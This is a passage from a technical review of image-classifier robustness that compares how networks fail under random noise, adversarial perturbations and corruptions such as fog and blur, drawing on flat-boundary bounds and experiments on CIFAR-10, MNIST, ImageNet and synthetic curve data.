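If the ratio of δ to ε stays fixed, the bound falls exponentially as n grows. When the noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is 49% in three dimensions and about one in ten million in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

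A model with two balls extends the argument from one image to whole classes. Each class is a ball of radius 1, and the centres are 2ε apart, so for small ε the balls overlap almost completely. The classifier is the plane halfway between the centres. It is still very accurate, because nearly every point in a high-dimensional ball lies close to the slice through the ball's centre parallel to this plane, and is therefore about ε from the plane on the correct side.

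With ε = 0.1, 3,072 dimensions and points spread evenly through each ball, the theorems guarantee that the classifier mislabels at most about one point in ten million. A well-chosen change of length 0.15 fools it on at least 98.9% of points, while a random change of length 1 fools it on at most 2.1% (the true figure is closer to 0.004%). Sutton and colleagues also prove that a change that pushes one point well past the boundary almost always fools the classifier on other points of the same class.

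These results extend to boundaries that rise and fall around a plane with a slope of at most L. Over the length of the noise, such a boundary can come closer to the image by up to L times that length. The extended theorem is therefore informative only if L is smaller than the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the noise. If the noise is ten times as long as that distance, L must be below about 0.1.

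### How a margin hides the boundary

Sutton and colleagues trace the paradox to the margin, the empty space between each class and the boundary. In their model, each class fills half a ball, and the flat sides of the two halves face each other across a gap of 2ε, with the boundary in the middle. With ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, a random change of length 1 has at most a 1 in 20 million chance of changing the label. Without the gap, the same noise changes the label about a quarter of the time, regardless of the number of dimensions.

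To have this effect, the margin must be wide compared with the distance that noise typically moves a point towards or away from the boundary. For a random change of length 1, that distance is about 1/√n, which is 0.018 here. A margin of 0.1 is more than five times as wide, so noise almost never crosses it. A margin of 0.01 is about half as wide and would cut the failure rate from 25% to about 12%. Dividing the distance d by σ in the flat-boundary formula is the same comparison. A margin that blocks noise of one strength can therefore still be crossed by stronger noise.

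### Two thousand random changes per picture

Sutton and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes) and in a selection of German traffic signs. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images.

Their attack calculated once, at the original picture, the direction that increases the network's loss fastest. It then tried 256 evenly spaced lengths up to 5 in that direction and recorded the shortest one that switched the label. If none did, they counted the picture as not attackable. For each attackable picture, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the recorded attack length. They counted the picture as failing if any of them switched its label.

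| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Attackable, of those labelled correctly | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Of those, failing in noise 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
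| 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The first three columns are medians over pairs of classes, and the results vary widely between pairs. Across the nine CIFAR-10 pairs, the share of pictures that failed in noise ten times as long as the attack ranged from 6.4% to 45.1%.

The figure of 40.57% is also not an error rate in noise, because a picture counted as a failure if the network mislabelled even one of its 2,000 noisy copies. In the task of telling cats from aeroplanes, a change of length 1.94 was enough for the attack to fool the network on one cat. Noise of length 19.41 fooled it on 83 of the 2,000 copies, or 4.15%. On one aeroplane, the attack needed a change of length 0.39, and noise of length 3.92 fooled the network on 4 of the 2,000 copies. Both pictures count as failures in the table, though the network labelled more than 95% of the noisy copies of each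 correctly.

### Ten times the distance, or twenty-four

The two papers cover different parts of the same curve of failure probability against noise size. Franceschi and colleagues define robustness to noise as the smallest noise that reaches a chosen failure probability. Ford and colleagues essentially use this definition when they look for the σ that gives a 1% error rate. By the flat-boundary formula, noise of that strength on CIFAR-10 is about 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues fix the noise length instead, and stop at ten times that distance.

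When the boundary is flat, noise ten times as long as the distance from the image to the boundary causes almost no errors. On CIFAR-10, the noise must be about 17 times as long as that distance to produce one expected error in 2,000 noisy copies. Franceschi and colleagues prove general bounds for linear classifiers that are consistent with this, with a 1% error rate requiring noise at least 18 times as long as the distance. A network could therefore fit the 2019 formula perfectly and still look almost immune to noise in a test that stops at ten times the distance.

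The formulas are also consistent. For Gaussian noise, δ is about σ√n, and as n grows the bound approaches ½exp(−ε²/2σ²), a standard upper limit on the flat-boundary model's error rate, Φ(−ε/σ). For a boundary at distance ε = 0.23 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 3.3%, while the exact error rate is 1%.

The choice of noise length also affects the comparison between datasets. Sutton and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks failed less often in noise because the pictures have many more pixel values. The flat-boundary model supports them, because with more pixel values, noise has to be longer relative to the distance to the boundary to cause errors at the same rate. On ImageNet, it has to be about 167 times as long as that distance to cause errors 1% of the time. Noise ten times as long is therefore a much weaker test on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the low failure rates don't show that ImageNet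 networks cope better with noise of a given σ.

Their practical warning still has some merit. A noise test can find a boundary only if noise strong enough to reach it leaves the picture recognisable. On CIFAR-10, an image at a distance of 1.25 from its nearest error would need noise of length 30 to produce a 1% error rate, but two random points in the space of such images are only about 22.6 apart. A test that used weaker noise on this image would have to detect much rarer errors.

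*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) addresses errors that are too rare for plain sampling to find easily. It adapts multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. The method keeps the random samples that come closest to an error, generates new samples around them, and repeats until some are errors. Multiplying the shares that survive each round gives the probability. If a tenth survive each time, a probability of one in 100 million takes eight rounds. Any error the method finds is certain, but if it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate. The exponential number of samples that Sutton and colleagues describe thus applies to drawing independent samples until one fails.

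### Why the noise found so many errors

The different noise lengths explain why most pictures survived, but not why so many failed. If the recorded attack lengths were the true distances to a flat boundary, even the noise ten times as long should have caused almost no failures on CIFAR-10.

| Noise length, relative to the attack | Largest share of copies that can fail | Pictures expected to fail at least once in 2,000 | Pictures that did | Overestimate of the distance needed |
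|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10⁻¹⁹² | practically none | 0.17% | 8-fold |
| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | practically none | 2.57% | 3.3-fold |
| 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | at most 0.02% | 40.57% | 1.6-fold |

The second and third columns follow from the bound. The last column shows how many times the true distance the recorded length would have to be for an image to have a 50% chance of failing at least once.

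One explanation is that the attack overestimated the distance. Sutton and colleagues note that it gives only an upper limit, which was probably often well above the true distance. Their attack never updates its direction, whereas PGD recalculates it at every step. They prove that the initial direction is the best one in a linear classifier, but it may not be in a trained network. The attack also found no error within a length of 5 on about 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 47% of the Fashion-MNIST pictures, and ordinary networks are rarely that robust.

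For a few pictures, the published results prove that the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. Besides the multiples in the table, the researchers tested random changes no longer than the attack's own. If such a change fools the classifier, there must be an error closer than the one the attack recorded. This happened in six of the nine CIFAR-10 pairs, most often for birds and cats, where it affected about four of roughly 1,530 test pictures. The spacing of the attack's steps may be partly responsible. The shortest change it tried had a length of about 0.02, so it would record 0.02 even for a picture 0.001 from the boundary.

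If the recorded distance to an error were at least 1.6 times the true distance for two-fifths of the pictures, that would explain the results at ten times the length. The two examples fit this. If the boundary is flat, the cat's 83 failures imply an error about 0.61 away, less than a third of the recorded 1.94, and the aeroplane's 4 failures imply one about 0.20 away, roughly half of the recorded 0.39.

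Another possibility is that the boundary curves around the image, which brings it closer to the noisy copies than a flat boundary would be. Within the curvature limit of the 2016 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, this reduces the length of noise needed to cause an error by at most an eighth, but stronger curvature could reduce it much more. If the boundary curved towards the image equally in every direction, like a sphere, and the noise were ten times as long as its distance from the image, a gentle curve with a radius of about 130 times that distance would be enough to give the image an even chance of being misclassified. However, in the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Paiton and colleagues measured, the average curvature tended to be away from the image.

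The noise may also have reached parts of the boundary unrelated to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues did not clip the noisy pictures to the valid range before classifying them, and in the cat example some pixel values changed by more than 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network's labels for such inputs depend partly on how it behaves far from any real picture.

The differences between pairs of classes are inconclusive. Failure rates under random noise were lowest, at 6% to 7%, in the three pairs where the attack needed the shortest changes on average. The longer distances recorded for the other pairs could mean that the attack did badly on them. Those pictures also received more noise, because the length of the noise was a multiple of the length of the attack's change.

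Overestimated distances are the better-supported explanation for the CIFAR-10 failures, because some distances were certainly overestimated and a modest error would be enough. On ImageNet, the distances would have to be overestimated about 11-fold, which is harder to explain by a poorly chosen direction. But very few ImageNet pictures failed, and some may have been so close to the boundary that the attack's first step was many times longer than the distance to it. Repeating the experiment with PGD distances would show how many failures remain unexplained.

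### A digit network that resists attacks and fails in noise

A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST digits is a clearer exception, but it shows the opposite pattern. Adversarial training made it resist changes of up to about 0.3 in every pixel value, but Ford and colleagues found that it handles most kinds of noise worse than an ordinary network.

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
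|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, each pixel turned black with probability 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random warping of the picture | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3, limited to the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |

This is probably because the network learned to threshold its input. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can first round dark pixels to black and bright ones to white, which removes any change too small to move a pixel across the threshold. Earlier researchers had noticed that thresholding makes robustness to small l-infinity changes easy to achieve on MNIST, and that this particular network seems to use it.

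Gaussian noise can change a single pixel by any amount. If the threshold is 0.5, noise at σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of the black background pixels past it, and rounding turns each one into a full white speck, roughly 30 in a typical digit. An attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 has the same l2 length as this noise, 8.4, but leaves no specks. Thresholding cannot help against pepper noise either, because that noise turns white pixels completely black. This explanation accounts for both results, but Ford and colleagues didn't test it by changing the threshold.

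Thresholding also violates the assumption of a flat boundary. If a linear classifier with equal weights on all pixels withstood every change of 0.3 per pixel, its boundary would be at least 8.4 away in the l2 norm. That is 28 times σ, so the classifier would almost never fail in this noise. The real network failed on 21.8% of the noisy digits.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that reducing one kind of failure must reduce the other. It is weaker evidence against the link between noise and l2 distance, because the network was made robust to l-infinity changes. Changing four pixels by 0.6 each moves them across a threshold at 0.5, but the l2 length of that change is only 1.2. The network may therefore have l2 errors quite close to the digits, and the MNIST results don't include the l2 distances needed to check. Thresholding also depends on the images being black and white. On the colour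 photographs of CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased both the distance to the nearest error and the noise the network could tolerate.

The last row of the table is puzzling even for the ordinary network. According to the published description, the researchers drew Gaussian noise and kept only the part that lay in 100 chosen directions. With a single flat boundary, discarding part of the noise can never cause more errors. With any number of flat boundaries, the full noise must cause at least half as many errors as the kept part. But the error rate was 36.7% with the kept part and only 3.1% with the full noise. Either the ordinary network's boundary is also far from flat on MNIST, or the researchers rescaled the noise in a way that isn't in the description.

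### Features that share dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports a third apparent separation between the two kinds of failure. It is the conference version of the 2025 study in which compressing a network's internal representation lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures but hardly changed accuracy under attack.

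Their explanation of adversarial examples starts inside the network. A network represents each feature it has learned, such as evidence for "truck", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition, and it lets features interfere. When the network reads off feature j from its activations h, it gets

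vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where aⱼ is the true strength of the feature, vⱼ is its direction (of length 1), and the sum runs over all the other features. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can nudge many features slightly, choosing each sign so that the interference adds up in favour of the wrong class.

Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network must compress the input to m dimensions and then identify which of k classes is correct. Because the task has an exact rule, the researchers could check whether an attack had left the correct answer unchanged.

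For this network they derived the best attack from the overlaps between directions. The attacks PGD found matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The account may also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into similar arrangements of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data.

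Superposition may be a shared cause of adversarial and random-noise failures. The artificial network is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is exactly flat. If interference moves that boundary closer to an input, a smaller attack can cross it and, by the flat-boundary formula, random noise will cross it more often.

Stevinson and colleagues found this apparent separation in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification step and varied its width from 2 to 10 dimensions. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with common corruptions, and under PGD attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

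| Width of the narrow layer | Unaltered pictures | Corrupted pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

They argue that if vulnerability came simply from a loss of capacity, both kinds of robustness would have declined together. Only accuracy on corrupted images followed accuracy on clean images, so they take the result as support for a more specific cause.

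These figures may reflect a floor effect. An attacker can make a network wrong every time, so the lowest possible accuracy is zero, not the 10% that guessing would give. Even so, accuracy under attack could fall by at most 13.8 points, about half of what accuracy on corrupted pictures lost. The experiment can hardly detect an increase in vulnerability, because it used only one attack size, which already defeats the widest network on most pictures.

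The decline on corrupted pictures is also misleading because accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by the same proportion, 35%. At every width, accuracy on corrupted pictures was between 85% and 87% of accuracy on unaltered ones. The narrowest network was worse at recognising pictures in general, with no sign that corruption had become more harmful to it. Accuracy under attack rose slightly as a share of accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 15% to 20%. If narrowing the layer had made the network easier to attack, this share should have fallen, although the pictures that the narrowest network still gets right are probably easy ones.

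The CIFAR-10-C averages also include blur, fog and other damage, so they don't show how the error rate on noise changed. A better test would use smaller attacks, or measure the distance to the nearest error on pictures that every network labels correctly. It could also use ResNet-50, which Stevinson and colleagues trained with the same narrow layers. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% while the average overlap between class directions rose from 0.12 to 0.60. They don't report that network's accuracy on attacked or corrupted pictures.

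The transformers offer better evidence that attacks exploit interference. An attack that turns a truck into a car also raises or lowers the scores of unrelated classes, such as ships and horses. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer was two dimensions wide, but the correlation fell to 0.16 at ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and that it may matter most when capacity is limited.

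## Training on one kind of failure and testing on the other

Images that a network often misclassifies under random noise also tend to need only a small adversarial change to be misclassified, but this may only mean that some images are hard. A blurry cat that looks like a dog could be misclassified under any disturbance. A training experiment avoids this problem by keeping the test images the same and changing the training data. If a network trained on random noise, but never on adversarial examples, becomes harder to attack, the training has changed something that affects both kinds of failure.

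That doesn't prove a single cause, because training adjusts every weight in the network at once. Noise training might remove scattered errors that only noise reaches and, separately, move the nearest boundary farther from the image. The flat-boundary formula helps distinguish one cause from two. With a single flat boundary, the distance to the nearest error is always 2.33 times the noise level that produces a 1% error rate. Two unrelated improvements would keep that ratio only by coincidence.

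### Cross-effects on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks on three kinds of noise from CIFAR-10-C. Shot noise resembles the grain in a photo taken in low light, speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels, and impulse noise sets randomly chosen pixel values to their minimum or maximum. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

| Training | Shot noise | Speckle noise | Impulse noise |
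|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 62.8% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 81.5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training therefore removed more than half of the errors on images with shot noise, although its purpose was to resist small, deliberate changes. The effect is larger than the table suggests, because the adversarially trained network labels only 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Shot noise lowers its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 36 for the ordinary network. It scores lower than the network trained on mild noise, but much of that gap comes from images that it gets wrong even without noise.

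The gain on impulse noise is smaller, probably because the training attacks could change each value by at most 8/255, while impulse noise changes a few values by far more. The adversarially trained MNIST network had a similar weakness to pepper noise.

The ranking reverses under adversarial attack. When Ford and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps, adversarial training protected better than noise training, whose benefit they describe as moderate. Their distance measurements show the same pattern. Both kinds of training increased the noise level that an image tolerates and the distance to its nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

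The assumption of a single flat decision boundary fits the noise-trained networks better than the adversarially trained one. A lower error rate in noise therefore explains only part of the distance that adversarial training appears to add between images and that boundary.

On ImageNet, the comparison covers only noise training, because no suitable adversarially trained network was publicly available in 2019. Training with noise of σ up to 0.4 raised accuracy on images with shot noise from 38.7% to 67.5%.

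### Errors that survive noise training

Why does noise training give only moderate protection? One reason is that it leaves many errors in noise. Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at a range of noise levels:

| Noise level σ | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy training images | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on noisy test images | 94.8% | 90.4% | 77.5% | 62.2% |

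The noise is new each time a network processes an image, so the networks cannot have memorised particular noisy copies. They learned to recognise the training photographs despite the noise, but this ability only partly carried over to new photographs.

By the flat-boundary formula, the nearest error is 0.46 away for an image with an error rate of 0.1% at σ = 0.15, but only 0.11 away if the error rate is 22.5%. These figures are rough, because the table gives averages and individual images differ widely. Still, a network that errs this often on test images with added noise should have adversarial examples close to many of those images.

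Adversarial training leaves a similar gap. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 46% of attacked test images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, a 2018 paper by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, found that robustness to attacks did not carry over to test images. Ford and colleagues cite this finding as another similarity between the two failures. The similarity is weak evidence for a shared cause, though, because any task that is hard to learn from 50,000 photographs would produce such a gap.

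The gap in robustness between training and test images seems to appear only when training targets the failure. Ordinary training on an image did not make the CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues any harder to fool on it. The attack succeeded on a median of 91.9% of correctly labelled training images and 90.0% of test images.

On ImageNet, by contrast, networks fail on many of the noisy images they trained on, so more training images alone may not be enough. After training with σ up to 0.4, Ford and colleagues' network correctly labelled 78.3% of noisy training images and 65.2% of noisy test images. This 13-point gap is about the same as on clean images, where it correctly labelled 87.7% and 74.2%.

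### Noise training that barely helped

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise and reached a much more negative conclusion. Even large random changes during training did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attacks, and accuracy dropped sharply. They suggest that noise training may need a preliminary step that reduces the number of dimensions in the data. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

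| | Ford and colleagues | Sutton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large standard design | Small convolutional network with about 1.3 million weights |
| Task | All ten classes | One pair of classes at a time |
| Training images | 50,000 | 10,000 per pair |
| Length of the training noise | From 0 up to 5.5, or from 0 up to 22 | About 3.2, 16 or 32 |
| Attack | PGD, which updates its direction at every step | One direction, calculated at the start |
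| Measure of robustness | Distance to the nearest error, up to 1, and accuracy under small attacks | Whether the attack finds an error within a length of 5 |

The noise sizes probably explain much of the lost accuracy. Sutton and colleagues changed each pixel value by an amount drawn uniformly between −a and a, with a set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1, or drew the whole change from a ball of matching size. Gaussian noise of the same lengths would have σ of about 0.06, 0.29 and 0.58, respectively. The largest changes are longer than the typical distance between two random points in the image space, so little of the picture may remain recognisable.

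Nearly every training image also received noise of close to the full length, but accuracy was tested on clean images, which the networks had hardly seen in training. Ford and colleagues varied the noise level, so some of their training images were almost clean. With σ up to 0.4, their ImageNet network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.7 points, from 75.9% to 74.2%. A later study, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), likewise found that small amounts of training noise help networks in noisy conditions, while larger amounts reduce accuracy.

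The negative result on attacks depends heavily on how susceptibility is measured. The attack can search up to a distance of 5, so an image would still count as susceptible if noise training moved its nearest error from 0.5 to 2 away. A flat boundary lies 5 away only if the network makes almost no errors even in very heavy noise, and no CIFAR-10 network comes close to that. The flat-boundary formula therefore predicts that noise training will hardly change the number of susceptible images, even if it greatly increases the typical distance to an error.

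The single-direction attack may also have hidden some improvement. Noise training could smooth a network's response, so that the direction calculated at the image points more accurately towards the boundary. The attack would then find errors that it misses in an ordinary network, and measured susceptibility could stay the same or rise while the distance to the boundary grew. This is speculation, but attacking the same networks with PGD would test it.

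The smaller network and training set may also have contributed, since recognising new images in noise seems to require a lot of data. Each group used a single design for its noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, so the effect of architecture is unknown. The current results are compatible, because noise training can move errors moderately further away, as Ford and colleagues found, and still leave them within reach of an attack of length 5.

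### A task with almost unlimited data

If a shortage of training images limits the benefit of noise training on CIFAR-10, noise training should help more when images are plentiful. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a task for which a computer can generate any number of correctly labelled pictures. Each picture is 60 × 60 pixels and contains a random curve, and the network must classify whether the curve crosses itself.

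The researchers trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million different pictures, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet. It labelled 98.75% of new pictures correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on difficult curves, meaning those whose true label would change after only a small alteration. The smallest alteration tested was enough to change the true label of 53% of the misclassified curves, compared with 6% of all curves.

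The network was not robust, despite plentiful data and high accuracy. A PGD attack of length 0.15, which changes the average pixel value by less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. The attack worked on both easy and difficult curves.

Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to the data manifold, meaning the pictures that the drawing program can produce. The attacker could no longer change pixels directly and had to adjust the 1,200 numbers that define the curve. They recalculated the correct label after each attack, because such changes can make a curve cross itself or stop crossing itself. Of the nine attack sizes they tried, the most effective still left the network 94.8% accurate. Restricting the attack in this way thus removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors. (The comparison is approximate, since a step in the curve's parameters and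 a step in pixel values are on different scales.)

Their explanation is that ordinary training gives a network no information about pictures just outside the manifold. The network still has to label these pictures, and an attacker can exploit the many it gets wrong. Training on noisy copies supplies the information by showing the network correctly labelled pictures all around each original.

To test this, they trained a network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08, which raised its accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of its remaining adversarial errors, like its ordinary mistakes, were on curves close to the true boundary between the two classes. The large gain in accuracy is plausible under the flat-boundary formula, which implies that an image can withstand a change of 0.15 if the network mislabels fewer than 3% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.08. That is much easier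 to achieve with 66 million training pictures than with 50,000.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training against noise can also remove adversarial examples. It also suggests a common cause, the lack of training data just outside the manifold, which would leave a network prone to mistakes on both noisy and adversarial inputs. But noise training may also make the network's response smoother or make it rely more on larger features of the curve, and the experiment does not separate these effects from that of the added data.

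The benefit was harder to maintain at higher resolution. On pictures of 120 × 120 pixels, a noise-trained network kept 96.50% accuracy under an attack of length 0.15, better than at the lower resolution. However, Kindermans and Staats argue that the attack should be twice as long, because the pictures have four times as many pixels and the average change to each pixel should stay the same. Against an attack of length 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%. Stronger training noise might make up the difference, since larger pictures remain recognisable in heavier noise.

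They suggest that noise training worked less well for Ford and colleagues partly because photographs are scarcer than computer-drawn curves and some ImageNet pictures have more than one reasonable label. They expect more and cleaner photographs to make noise training somewhat more effective, but not to eliminate adversarial examples.

### Later experiments

Several recent studies treat resistance to random changes and resistance to attacks as separate goals. *PRBench* (2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random change leaves the network's answer the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to withstand most changes instead of all of them. It reports that this reduces the usual loss of accuracy and takes much less computation than adversarial training.

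Training on random changes can leave a network open to adversarial attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which such training improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero. The effect depends largely on the size of the noise, which may explain why the results on Gaussian augmentation seem to contradict this finding.

A common CIFAR-10 attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Uniform random noise within that limit has a standard deviation of only 0.018 per value. Even if a network mislabels just one in a million noisy copies of an image, a flat decision boundary could be as close as 0.09 to the original. The attack can move the image up to 1.74, about 20 times as far. To protect against the attack, training noise therefore has to move the image much farther than the attack does. This may be why noise training failed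 in the early digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, where the noise changed each pixel by no more than the attack did.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested the connection inside the network. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, fed it clean and disturbed versions of the same pictures, and recorded how the disturbance changed the activations in one layer. They then added random noise to that layer, shaped to vary most in the directions the disturbance had affected most, and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

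Noise shaped by Gaussian corruption protected the network against attacks about as well as noise shaped by the attacks themselves. Under a weak version of AutoPGD, a refined form of PGD, accuracy was 69% with the Gaussian shape and 72% with the AutoPGD shape. Under a much stronger version, it was 33% and 25%, respectively. Noise of equal strength in every direction protected the network much less. In a test at nearly the same high attack strength, accuracy was 4% with this noise and 33% with noise shaped by AutoPGD.

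These results suggest that Gaussian noise and attacks disturb a network's activations in similar directions, which a shared boundary alone would not guarantee. But the shaped noise gave only partial protection. Under a PGD attack of intermediate strength, accuracy was 57% with the shaped noise and 74% with adversarial training. Preble and colleagues also found that shaping the noise with impulse noise or snow gave less protection against attacks than shaping it with Gaussian noise, and that the other corruptions gave little or none.

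## Blur, fog and contrast, and the features networks rely on

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the error rate in noise can be used to calculate the distance to a flat boundary. Most damage to real photographs instead moves a given image by a large step z in a particular direction. Fog adds a smooth, pale layer, a loss of contrast moves every pixel value towards the average, and blur mixes neighbouring pixels. With a flat boundary at distance d, the step causes an error if u·z ≥ d, where u is the direction straight towards the boundary. Training on noise or on attacks can increase d but also turn u towards the direction in which fog moves the image. The flat-boundary formula therefore cannot be used to predict errors in fog, and whether robustness carries over has to be measured for each kind of damage.

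Ford and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10-C with the same four networks that they had tested on noise.

| Corruption and severity | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7% | 86.7% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| Contrast, middle | 93.7% | 82.1% | 63.7% | 36.5% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
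| Fog, mildest | 94.9% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 78.9% |
| Fog, middle | 94.0% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 52.0% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

The network trained on mild noise was the most accurate on shot noise, but its accuracy was only 19.4% under the most severe loss of contrast, where guessing would give 10%. The adversarially trained network lost less accuracy. It was already less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered pictures, and severe loss of contrast lowered its accuracy by a further 32 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the ordinary network.

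Adversarial training mostly helps with blur. It raised average accuracy on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, from 51.1% to 80.2%. The gains on Gaussian blur (75.3% to 82.1%) and zoom blur (79.9% to 82.8%) were smaller, and accuracy on defocus and motion blur fell by a point or two. The adversarially trained network is only 4 to 7 points less accurate on any kind of blur than on clean pictures. Training on mild noise did nearly as well on glass blur, at 79.6%, but reduced accuracy on the other four kinds.

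The ImageNet results depend on the file format. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, noise training lowered accuracy on the most severe fog from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the public version of ImageNet-C, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 40.3%, and on the mildest fog the noise-trained network was slightly more accurate. Compression leaves faint artefacts that hurt the ordinary network more, so tests on the public files understate the harm from noise training.

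### Coarse and fine patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), offers an explanation for these gains and losses. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, which are light and dark stripes of a certain width and direction, and the Fourier transform calculates how strongly each pattern contributes. The wide stripes, called low spatial frequencies, carry gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground, while the narrow ones, called high spatial frequencies, carry edges, texture and grain.

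Low frequencies are by far the strongest in photographs. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur mainly removes high frequencies. Fog mostly changes low frequencies. Lowering the contrast does too, because fading a picture towards its average subtracts a fraction of the picture itself, which is mostly low frequencies.

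Yin and colleagues mapped a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding wave patterns to test images, one at a time, and recording the error rate for each. On CIFAR-10, each pattern had an l2 length of 4. The normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest.

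They also filtered Gaussian noise to keep only certain frequencies, then scaled it to a length of 8. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies (a 3 × 3 square of the 32 × 32 waves), the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. On high-frequency noise, the other two did far better.

In the flat-boundary model, noise of length L spread over all n dimensions typically moves an image towards the boundary by about L/√n. If the same length is confined to k dimensions that contain a share s of the squared length of u, the typical movement is L√(s/k). The 3 × 3 square covers 27 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, including all three colours, so low-frequency noise is more harmful than ordinary noise of the same length when s exceeds 27/3,072, or 0.9%. If training raised s to 10%, low-frequency noise would move images 3.4 times as far towards the boundary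 as ordinary noise of the same length. A network with a more distant boundary can therefore make fewer errors in ordinary noise but more errors in fog.

Both kinds of training push a network towards low frequencies because they make fine detail less reliable. Noise of equal strength at every frequency hides the faint fine detail in a photograph but leaves the strong coarse patterns readable, so a network trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore the detail. An attacker limited to small changes can likewise erase or reverse a faint pattern more easily than a strong one. Either kind of training therefore leaves the network relying on coarse structure, which fog and loss of contrast alter most.

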